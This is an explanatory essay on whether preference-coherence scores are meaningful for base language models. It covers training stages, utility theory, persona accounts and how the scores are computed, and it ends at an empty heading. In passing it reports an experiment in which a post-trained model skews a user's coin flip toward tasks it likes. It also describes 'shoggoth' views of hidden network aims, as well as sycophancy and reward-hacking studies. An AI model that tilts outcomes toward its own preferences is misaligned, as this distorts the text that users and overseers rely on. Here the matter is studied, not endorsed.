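# Do preference-coherence scores mean anything for base language models?

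## Base models, preferences and the question of coherence

In research on language models, preference coherence is the degree to which a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. Researchers estimate it by asking a model many short questions of the same form. A typical question might ask whether the model would prefer Option A, "you receive a ceramic mug", or Option B, "you receive $5,000", and request a single letter in reply. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models such questions about 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a rise in US interest rates and a devastating asteroid impact. The larger models' answers came close to forming a single ranking, and the paper concludes that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

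If a chat assistant answers B to the mug question, it is at least natural to say that the assistant prefers the money, since its developer trained it to answer as one particular character. A base model has had no such training. It has learned to predict text by many authors, and its "B" is a prediction of the next letter in a document containing this question. That letter could reflect the apparent tastes of the document's author, or the fact that nearly everyone would take the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent may be a person or a group. On one common account, the simulator view, a base model produces the text of many characters without being any of them, so it is not obvious which agent would hold the preference.

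### How a base model comes to give an answer

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes two broad stages in making a language model. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of web pages, books, papers and code, and training adjusts it to give the highest possible probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. The paper calls a model that has had only this stage a base model.

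The step from a pretrained model to a letter is short. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, which the experimenter usually sets. Software then "samples" a token, meaning that it draws one at random with these probabilities. Suppose that after the mug question the logit for "B" is one unit higher than the logit for "A". Counting only the draws that give one of these two tokens, "B" comes out 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and its share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At any temperature above zero, the other tokens keep some probability, so the continuation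 may be neither letter.

Buchanan and Foster point out that softmax has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility plus some random noise, with the logits in place of the utilities. This holds for any use of softmax, including predicting the next word of a recipe, so it does not show that a model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster treat whether a model's choices obey the rules that would justify talk of such preferences as a separate question to settle by experiment.

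The second stage, post-training, aims to produce a model that follows instructions. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the training signal. Preference tuning adds a rejected response to each pair and makes the good response more probable relative to the rejected one. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards, for example, correct answers to mathematics problems. The resulting assistant is supposed to continue a question by answering it.

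Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints a question, follows it with a wrong answer, and then explains the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing that pattern, so the output is poor evidence of what the model can work out. Their example concerns reasoning, where answers can at least be checked against a key. The same problem seems to apply to preferences, where it may be harder to spot because there is no key to help a reader tell that an answer such as "A, the mug" belonged to a joke or to a lesson on irrational choice.

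### "Base" is a matter of degree

Base models are clearly defined, but their training data increasingly blur the line between them and post-trained models. Many developers now add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so the result still counts as a base model. But *SynthTools* (2025), a paper on training models to use software tools, describes the mid-training text as higher in quality than pretraining text and "often instruction-formatted".

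The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all of its training data. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the base model went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and a last phase of 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught it to handle long documents. About 6% of the mid-training mix is instruction data, and about 8% is "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning that other models wrote out. Sources that the report labels synthetic make up roughly 58% of the mix. Two parts of the mix matter particularly for a forced choice. One is a sample of the instruction-tuning set for Tülu 3, an earlier post-trained model, so the "base" model's training includes text used to post-train another model. The other is 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini,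 itself a post-trained model, wrote from Reddit threads.

The developers did this on purpose. In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, including the instruction data and thinking traces raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. They kept the conversations but replaced the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's with plain line breaks, because a model trained on the markers printed them in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. Someone who looks for chat formatting as a sign of assistant training would therefore miss it in this model.

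It is hard to say how much this matters. The six billion tokens of instruction data are about 0.1% of Olmo 3 Base's training data, but they come late in training, and Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end.

Other training recipes go further. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 1.15 trillion tokens of mid-training, about 80% of them synthetic. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into billions of instruction-answer pairs and pretrains models from scratch on those alone. A model trained this way meets the definition of a base model because it has had no post-training, but the label is misleading for most purposes because the training data contains hardly anything except requests and responses.

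*It's All Training* (2026) provides evidence that the difference affects forced choices. It introduces SYNTH, a corpus that combines instructions, reasoning and multiple-choice questions in a single training stage, and compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on it with two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Without post-training, the SYNTH model could answer multiple-choice questions, but neither of the other two gave valid answers. These models are very small, and larger ones may well learn the format from ordinary web text. Still, the result suggests that the ability to answer "A" or "B", which a coherence score requires, can come from instruction-like data.

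*Trinity Large*, from the American developer Arcee AI, announces two untuned checkpoints (saved states of a model) from the same training run. "Base" was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens. "TrueBase" is a snapshot at 10 trillion, before any instruction data, and the company describes it as "what many would consider a true base model". Arcee AI recommends TrueBase for research and probing on the model card. Comparing the two checkpoints' coherence scores would be interesting but would not isolate the effect of the instruction data, because the checkpoints also differ by seven trillion tokens of training. Even a developer that adds no instruction data has to deal with the large amount of machine-written text on the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model in its comparison that was not trained on the output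 of earlier language models.

Some papers also use "base model" to mean whatever model they started from before their own fine-tuning. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models fail at simple decisions with known costs, but its base models are six instruction-tuned checkpoints from the Gemma and Qwen families. The usage is common and harmless within the paper. However, the finding is not evidence about pretrained text predictors, and the title makes it easy for anyone searching for work on coherence in base models to think it is.

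### Preference, utility and cycles

What would it take for a set of answers to be coherent? The formal vocabulary is older than language models and fairly simple. Write X ≻ Y when an agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y when the agent is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y when one or the other holds, so that X is at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two conditions that matter most:

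- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from thinking the two losses equally bad. The forced-choice format hides this difference because the agent must answer with a letter for every pair. An indifferent agent and an agent with no view would both have to pick one, and over many repetitions both might split their answers evenly.

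A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The proof is short enough to give. Let u(X) be the number of options, X itself included, that X is at least as good as. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so u(X) is no smaller than u(Y). If X is strictly better, the count for X includes X and the count for Y does not, so u(X) is larger. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases, and the other direction holds because numbers are themselves complete and transitive. (The encyclopedia remarks that the representation can fail even on a finite set. This is a slip: the counterexample it cites, due to the economist Gerard Debreu, needs an infinite one.)

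If an agent prefers $5,000 to a kayak, the kayak to the mug, and the money to the mug, the counting rule gives utilities of 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 5,000, 600 and 8 would work equally well, as would any others in the same order. The utility function is therefore unique up to order-preserving changes. The numbers record a ranking, and the sizes of the gaps between them mean nothing without further assumptions.

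If the last answer is reversed, so that the agent prefers the mug to the money, the preferences form a cycle. No utility function fits them, because u(money) would have to be greater than itself. The classic argument against cycles is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. The collector can start with A, swap it for C, then for B, then for A again, and end with the same stamp and thirty cents less. Whether cycles are always irrational is disputed. An agent who compares boxes of Christmas ornaments by whichever ball differs noticeably can have a sensible reason for each choice and still have cyclic preferences.

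Cycles are harder to avoid by chance when there are more options. With three options, the three strict pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices avoid a cycle three times in four. With ten options, the chance that random choices produce a perfect ranking is about one in ten million. A long ranking without cycles therefore needs a better explanation than luck.

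Something other than a preference can also satisfy both conditions. A program that always picked the option with the longer description, and split evenly on ties, would do so perfectly, with word count as its utility function. So would any rule that scores options one at a time and picks the higher score. The encyclopedia notes that relations of better and worse seem to have the same structure whether or not they correspond to what we would ordinarily call a preference. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make a related criticism of the work of Mazeika and colleagues. They note that philosophers often argue that such representations are easy to obtain, and they suggest that the more telling test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases.

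### Why the base score matters

Most people will never use a base model, but its coherence matters because claims about post-training need a starting point. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, explains that companies selling access to closed models do not offer the base versions, so researchers cannot separate the effect of post-training from everything else that differs between models. The study therefore uses three open model families that come with a checkpoint from each stage, beginning with the base.

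Comparing an assistant with its base model can change the explanation of a behavior. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the internal components that lead an assistant to agree with a wrong answer once someone has stated it. Repeating the analysis on the base version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed that the mechanism was already there. Post-training had amplified it. The ten strongest early components had an average effect of 0.116 in the assistant and 0.051 in the base model. A fair comparison required rewriting the prompts so that the wrong answer appeared as a bare assertion, then running the assistant on the same wording.

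The same possibilities arise for values. If base models score low and assistants score high, post-training may have created a coherent set of values, or it may have enabled the model to express values that the base model could not express reliably. If both score high, the ranking was probably already in the pre-training text. If assistants score lower than base models, that would suggest that post-training had damaged the ranking. Ajayi and colleagues already use a base model, GLM-4.5 Base, as the baseline for fifteen configurations of post-trained models, and describe it as "a pre-training-only checkpoint". The developer's report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes mid-training stages with instruction data and synthetic records of agents at work, so the accuracy of that description depends on when in training the released checkpoint was saved.

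All of these readings assume that the score measures the same thing on both sides of the comparison, which is far from certain. A base model for which "A" and "B" are just two plausible next letters could score about as low as an agent whose strong preferences contradict one another.

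## What in a base model could hold a preference

Suppose a researcher asks a base model the mug question a hundred times, each time in a fresh context, and it answers "B", the money, eighty times. There are at least four accounts of what this result shows about whether the model prefers the money. Perhaps the characters whose text the model produces prefer the money, and the network itself prefers nothing. Perhaps nobody prefers anything, and the result only reflects a regularity in human writing. Some philosophers would say that if a utility function predicts the choices, there is nothing further to ask about whether the model has a preference. Or the network may have a leaning of its own, for instance because it writes as one particular character unless the text indicates another. The accounts differ on what a coherence score measures and, in some cases, on what the model would do next.

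### The persona holds it

On the simulator view, preferences belong to the persona. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe this view specifically for base models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, and credit it to an earlier writer known as Janus. The text so far usually fits many possible authors or characters, and the network's probabilities for the next token reflect all of them. Software then draws one token, which makes some characters more likely and others less. The network never has to settle on a single character.

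Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat system to think of an object and then puts yes-or-no questions to it. A human player would pick an object at the start and answer accordingly. The system picks nothing, and simply generates each answer so that it fits the earlier ones. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the system names something that fits. But if the person then regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name an entirely different object, which fits the earlier answers just as well. This could not happen if the system had really thought of an object at the start. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden monologue.)

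The secret object corresponds to the role that the model plays. Regenerating the reply to the mug question may likewise produce a different respondent each time, since the question alone fits someone short of cash, a joker, and someone writing a textbook on irrational choice. If the reply is "A, the mug", the joker and the textbook writer become more likely, and further answers in the same document should suit one of them.

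Shanahan and colleagues argue that a persona can appear to have preferences, to the extent that the model plays the part convincingly, but that the underlying network has no "beliefs, preferences, or goals of its own, not even simulated versions". They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a persona.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, are more willing to talk about a character's psychology. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They take the characters seriously because a model seems to need to keep track of what characters want in order to predict text about them well. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and David,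 who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is sensible to discuss David's goals, as one would with any character in a novel, even if it is risky to ascribe goals to the network.

They add that the model also has to represent the story's implicit author, who may want something different from either character. This makes forced choices harder to interpret. If a textbook quotes a pupil who picks the mug, the pupil prefers the mug but the textbook's author presumably does not, and a researcher can't tell from the letter "A" whether to attribute the answer to the pupil or the author.

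The main difficulty for the simulator view, at least as an account of coherence scores, is that a standard test provides hardly any text to establish a persona. David has a paragraph, but the respondent to the mug question has only one letter, and the next question starts in a new context. A utility function fitted to thousands of such answers would not belong to any one character, but at most to a crowd of them. Groups can hold preferences, but the usual examples, such as committees and firms, have some way of reaching a decision. Answers drawn at random from a crowd involve no such procedure, and pooling them can produce cyclic preferences even when every member has a consistent ranking.

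Some continuations have no speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and generated the rest of the file, including the programming language's version number. It would be odd to say that a persona chose the notebook over the poem. Claude Opus 4.6 is post-trained, but Marks and colleagues find that outside chat such models continue text much as base models do.

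### Nothing holds it

Perhaps, then, the letter "B" after the mug question is the same kind of output as the closing bracket of the notebook file, and only seems different because readers are used to treating such letters as answers. On this deflationary view, a high coherence score shows that human writing contains a consistent ranking and that the model has learned to reproduce it. A shop's price list also ranks every item consistently, but it has no preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferences, which are evaluations, from concepts that concern matters of fact, and which token usually comes next in a document is a matter of fact.

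Ajayi and colleagues come close to this position. They conclude that current models exhibit "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent valuation. Part of their evidence is that coherence varies by subject. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and checked whether a better version ever did worse than a lesser one against the same alternative. Across nine model configurations that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the choices passed this check in 68% of cases about life and species, but in only 40% about religion and 38% about personal freedom. People disagree more about religion and freedom, so they suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text.

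This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Of the 100 sets of outcomes in the experiment, one concerns religion, three concern personal freedom and four concern life and species, so the differences between subjects could easily come from the wording of a few items. The pattern could also come from post-training, because only one of the nine configurations is a base model.

There is better evidence that a model can reproduce human valuations. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked them which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The values the model put on several features of a life were also similar to those implied by people's answers.

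We would expect that result from a system that has learned the typical human answer. If 80% of people prefer the first of two lives, a model that always picks the first will match a random person 80% of the time. Two random people will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because each is sometimes in the minority. GPT-5.4 has no lifespan or career of the kind described in the stories, so its answers are more plausibly estimates of what people want than reports of what it wants. Because GPT-5.4 is post-trained, the study does not show that a base model would do equally well. But it makes the deflationary explanation credible, because it shows that a model can give human-like answers about goods it could not enjoy.

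The deflationary view is weakest in its claim of "only a statistical regularity". Human choices follow statistical regularities too, and they still express preferences. A regularity in the output is also weak evidence about the computation that produces it. Marks and colleagues point out that a model has to learn some method of multiplication to continue worked sums correctly, and it may similarly have to model characters' desires to continue text about them. The deflationary view is most convincing where something simple, such as typical prices, predicts the answers, and less convincing where accurate prediction requires working out what a particular person would want in an unfamiliar situation.

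A more moderate position is that coherent choices are relevant to having a preference but do not amount to one. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* accepts that models' paired choices are transitive and show quantitative trade-offs, as human choices do. But it treats whether the models have desires as a further question, and proposes a separate way to measure how far they do.

### Whatever a utility function predicts

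The dominant interpretation in economics and psychology today is that preferences are psychological. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them in terms of choice instead, with no reference to mental states. On that definition, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit to a model's choices are its preferences, provided that they predict the choices well, and we need not decide between the network, the persona and the crowd. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and he may have changed his mind himself.

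Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, offers a more careful defence. It holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an interpreter can best make sense of by attributing them. Daniel Dennett argued that if treating a system as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, the system really does have the beliefs and desires attributed to it. Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number assigned to a length measured. For an interpretationist, then, a consistent pattern of choices partly constitutes a preference, rather than merely being evidence of one inside the system.

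The standard objection is that utility functions are too easy to fit. No utility function fits a cycle, such as the one among the mug, the money and the kayak. So the strong version of the objection from Ajayi and colleagues, that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, is false if taken literally.

The claim becomes true if whoever fits the scores may redescribe the options. For example, "the mug when the alternative is money" and "the mug when the alternative is a kayak" could count as two different options. The three items then become six options, and no cycle remains. Scoring each chosen option 1 and each rejected option 0 fits the three choices perfectly, but this method would fit any other three choices just as well. The scores also can't predict the choice in a new pair, because both of its options would be new and have no scores.

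Moral philosophers make a similar move, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as consequentializing. They take a theory of duty, such as a list of commandments, and construct a ranking of outcomes with "the agent breaks no commandment" at the top. Choosing the best outcome by that ranking gives the same or nearly the same verdicts as the original theory in every possible case. This close fit does not by itself show that the original theory was about outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the objection that such a fit is easy to get to Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014), which belongs to a neighbouring debate about duty and expected utility. *Duty And Doubt*, a later contribution to that debate, remarks that even Isaacs does not endorse the 2014 paper, but the objection can stand without it.

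The objection is weaker than it may seem if the options stay fixed and the test includes new choices. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 500 numbers cannot reproduce an arbitrary set of answers to all of them. When so few numbers predict so many choices, the choices have a real structure, and the objection gives no reason to doubt it.

Many things with this structure still do not have preferences in any interesting sense, including the program that always picks the longer description. Dennett anticipated a similar problem with the example of a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay exactly where it is. That description would never turn out to be wrong, but it does not help anyone predict what the lectern will do, since people already know how furniture behaves. Attributing a desire is worthwhile only if it helps us predict more than a simpler description does. "It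 prefers long descriptions" fails this test because it adds nothing to "it picks the longer text".

For a base model, the competing description is that it continues the document as the document's likely author would. Both descriptions may predict that it chooses the money over the mug. Suppose we add a sentence at the top of the page saying that a monk who has renounced wealth filled in the questionnaire, and the answers reverse. The fixed utilities will predict the new answers badly, while the likely-author description will still work. Interpretationism therefore supports coherence scores less than it first appears to. It allows good predictions to establish a preference, but only if they hold up in a wide range of situations and beat those of the alternative descriptions, and a high score on one fixed set of questions shows neither.

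Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They identify problems both with attempts to detect goals from behaviour and with attempts to find them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An interpretationist may be comfortable with this, but it would mean that two researchers could attribute different preferences to the same base model without either being mistaken, and that a coherence score would measure how useful a description is to the person using it.

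### The network has a leaning of its own

The simulator view may also underestimate the network. A base model might write as one default persona whenever the text doesn't indicate who the author is. Or it might draw on many personas with fairly stable probabilities, so that the mug question consistently gets "B" about 80% of the time. Those probabilities belong to the network, and two base models trained on different text could have different ones. But they may not amount to a preference. A library with far more romances than physics books also has a stable skew, which comes from what people wrote and what the librarians bought.

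A default persona would be a better candidate for having preferences, because the same character would answer every question. The evidence that base models have one is indirect. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found an "Assistant Axis" in the internal activity of post-trained models, with the Assistant at one extreme and helpful, professional human types nearby. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. This shows that base models already distinguish such characters from others, but not that they write as one of them by default.

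The test format gives another reason to expect a default. The prompt that Ajayi and colleagues used ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". In recent training data, chatbots probably wrote much of the text that follows such instructions. Even a model with no post-training may therefore be most likely to answer as an AI assistant, especially one like Olmo 3 Base, whose mid-training included instruction data. If so, part of a base model's coherence could come from the post-training of other companies' models. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by presenting the same choices in a format that predates chatbots, such as an old magazine quiz.

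A bolder possibility is that something in the network has aims of its own, apart from any persona. Marks and colleagues discuss this for AI assistants. The "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature from horror fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the network has inscrutable goals and plays the Assistant for its own purposes. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, holds that the network is neutral and all the agency belongs to the characters it runs. The "router" view falls between them. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between personas until one held the user's attention, although no persona had that aim. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right.

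They offer much less support for such aims in base models. They note that people usually regard these models as mere predictors, and in a footnote they set aside the "especially extreme" view that a base model is already an agent. Ordinary pretraining also gives a reason to doubt that base models have such aims. The model's predictions do not affect which text comes next, so training never rewards the model for bringing about one outcome instead of another.

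In one of their experiments, the prompt is a message from a user who promises to give the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads means a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means code for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Because the user is speaking, the Assistant doesn't choose the outcome, and a pure text predictor has no obvious reason to favour either side of the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts, made from five liked tasks, five disliked ones and both assignments of heads and tails, and found the same tendency throughout. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

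Unlike the mug question, the design can separate a preference from an ordinary prediction. In this family of models, a preference that affects text outside the Assistant's own replies seems to appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues suggest two explanations that don't require an agent behind the persona: the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

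The result for the base model is less conclusive than it looks, because the tasks were ones the post-trained model liked or disliked, and a base model with different tastes could have shown no overall bias. But a default persona with ordinary human sympathies would presumably also prefer that a city not be poisoned, and if that persona had any influence on the coin, the results should have shown it. The experiment is evidence against a strong leaning towards good outcomes in one base model, but not against stable weights on personas, because even a persona with strong preferences would normally report a fair coin fairly.

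### What the four accounts predict

The easiest way to tell the accounts apart is to present the same choices under different conditions. A researcher can ask each question in a separate context, ask many questions in one context so that earlier answers remain in the prompt, or first describe the person who is answering.

The simulator view and the deflationary view make similar predictions in all three cases, because the habits of characters are also regularities of text. Testing an invented persona with an unusual combination of values might distinguish the two views. If the model extends those values sensibly to choices that no one is likely to have written about, it is probably doing more than repeating familiar associations. Interpretationism is mostly a view about how to describe the results, so its entries in the table are conditions for attributing a preference.

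| Account | Separate contexts | One context | After describing a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona holds the preference | Answers vary as different personas respond, and the pooled choices may not fit one ranking | Later answers fit earlier ones, as the text narrows down who is responding | Choices follow that persona's values, including in unfamiliar cases |
| Nothing holds it | Choices are consistent where human writing agrees, and change with wording and format | Answers continue whatever pattern is on the page, which may just be a run of the same letter | Choices match familiar types of people well and unusual ones badly |
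| A preference is whatever a utility function predicts | There is a preference if one set of utilities predicts new choices better than simpler descriptions do | It is the same preference if the same utilities still predict the choices | If different utilities now fit, the preference has changed |
| The network has its own leaning | The same leaning appears across wordings and formats | The leaning persists, or returns when earlier answers point the other way | Very different personas all shift slightly in the same direction |

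## How the coherence scores are computed

The four accounts disagree about what a coherence score measures, but computing one is fairly mechanical. Mazeika and colleagues give a model about 180,000 forced choices, summarise the answers with two numbers for each outcome, and check how well those numbers predict choices left out of the calculation. Several later studies reuse the method with small changes.

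### From outcomes to percentages

The procedure starts with 500 short descriptions of things that could happen. Some are addressed to the model, such as "You receive $10" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Others concern the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a new species in the Amazon rainforest.

The prompt presents each pair of outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The rest of the world is left unspecified, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model fills it in from its own default beliefs. A model that already believed cancer had been cured, for example, might assign fairly low utility to news of a cure. An assistant probably assumes much the same background for every question, but the background a base model assumes may depend on what sort of document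 the question seems to come from.

The model answers each question 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order. If it picks the money over the mug in 16 of the 20 answers, the researchers record an 80% preference for the money. A model that always answers "A" gets a preference of exactly 50%, because each outcome is Option A half the time.

Some responses contain neither letter. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure on other sets of outcomes, counts each of these responses as half a vote for each option. This hardly matters for an assistant that nearly always gives a letter. But if a base model gives a letter in only 10 of its 20 responses, and picks the money every time it does, it is scored as having a 75% preference for the money. A model that answered every question and chose the mug a quarter of the time would get the same score.

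Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers, so Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs as they go along:

1. They draw 500 pairs at random so that each outcome appears in two of them, put these to the model, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. They look for new pairs whose current utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. They put up to 500 of these pairs to the model, refit the utilities, and go back to step 2.

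The process stops at 8,965 pairs, or about 7% of the total. As in sorting a list, once the answers have put the asteroid impact far below the kayak, another comparison of the two would add little, while the order of the kayak and the horse may still be in doubt. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method predicts choices more accurately than asking the same number of questions about randomly selected pairs. For the final test, they use random pairs that were excluded from the fit.

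### Fitting the utilities

An ordinary utility function can't represent an 80% preference, because it only determines which option is better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normal distribution (a bell curve) of utilities with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each time the chooser compares two outcomes, it in effect draws one utility from each outcome's distribution and picks the outcome with the higher draw.

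If the two draws are independent, their difference also has a normal distribution, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chance that x wins is the chance that this difference is above zero:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It equals 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows.

Suppose the fit gives the $5,000 a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and gives the mug a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference in means is 1.4 and the denominator is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the predicted chance of choosing the money is Φ(1.4), or about 92%. Doubling both standard deviations would lower this to Φ(0.7), or about 76%, though the money would still have the higher mean.

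If the model chose the money 80% of the time, the predicted 92% is too high. The fitting software adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the predictions closer to the recorded percentages. It cannot fit each pair separately, because it also uses the mug's mean and standard deviation to predict the mug's comparisons with everything else.

The formula gives x more than a 50% chance exactly when μx is greater than μy. The fitted majority choices therefore always form a single ranking, even when the model's real choices contain a cycle.

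Fitting a Thurstonian model is a test only because the model's distributions are restricted. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), a work on the mathematics of perception, proves that a Thurstonian model with no restrictions can reproduce any pattern of same-or-different judgements, so no such data could count against it. The version that Mazeika and colleagues use can fail because it has only 1,000 parameters and must predict choices between new pairs, and it does fail when the answers are random.

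### Four scores

Researchers take several scores from these data, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- Average confidence is the average share of answers that go to the more popular option in each pair. An 80–20 split and a 20–80 split both count as 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%.
- Cycle rate is the share of sampled triples in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.
- Utility-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the model's majority choice. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same method to educational values, sets the dividing line at 0.5. A predicted 51% and a predicted 99% therefore count as the same prediction.
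- μ-decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one over the other. A pair at 50% contributes 0, a pair at 92% contributes 0.84, and a pair at 100% contributes 1.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) defines μ-decisiveness and reports it out of 100, with scores of 65.3 for Qwen3-14B and 84.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, both post-trained. The fitted utilities therefore give the favoured option in a pair an average chance of about 83% in the first model and 92% in the second. Apart from the scale, μ-decisiveness differs from average confidence only in using the fitted probabilities instead of the recorded percentages, which matters a great deal when the choices do not fit a ranking.

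To see how far the scores can diverge, suppose there are only three outcomes, the money, the kayak and the mug, and each chooser answers so many times that chance doesn't affect the results. The fit gives all three outcomes the same variance. We measure accuracy by fitting the utilities to two of the pairs and predicting the third, holding out each pair in turn.

| Chooser | Average confidence | Cycle rate | Utility-model accuracy | μ-decisiveness (out of 100) |
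|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks money over kayak 90% of the time, kayak over mug 90%, and money over mug 99.5% | 93% | 0% | 100% | 86 |
| Makes the same three choices, but only 54%, 54% and 58% of the time | 55% | 0% | 100% | 11 |
| Always picks money over kayak, kayak over mug, and mug over money | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The hesitant chooser in the second row has a perfectly consistent ranking, and the fitted utilities predict every majority choice. It still scores only 11 on μ-decisiveness because none of its preferences is strong. The chooser in the third row never hesitates, so its average confidence is 100%. But any two of its choices imply the opposite of the third, so the best fit gives all three outcomes the same mean utility.

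A low μ-decisiveness can therefore mean that a model's preferences contradict one another or only that they are weak. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, nonetheless uses the score as its measure of "preference coherence". It reports that the score rises with capability within model families, and that fine-tuning a model to show a specific fault lowered the score in almost every case. Nutter and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on invented documents lowered its score from 65.3 to an average of 33.4, which they describe as a loss of preference coherence. That may well be right, but the score could also drop this way if the model's preferences became weaker while their ranking stayed the same. Reporting accuracy on held-out pairs as well would help distinguish the two.

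Temperature creates a similar problem. In the earlier softmax example, a one-unit gap between the logits for "B" and "A" produced "B" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. If the fit matched those percentages, the pair would contribute 46 points to μ-decisiveness in the first case and 76 in the second, with no change in the network. Mazeika and colleagues checked the effect of temperature on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means at different temperatures. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but not that decisiveness is, because a correlation stays the same if all the gaps between utilities grow in proportion.

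### What Mazeika and colleagues found

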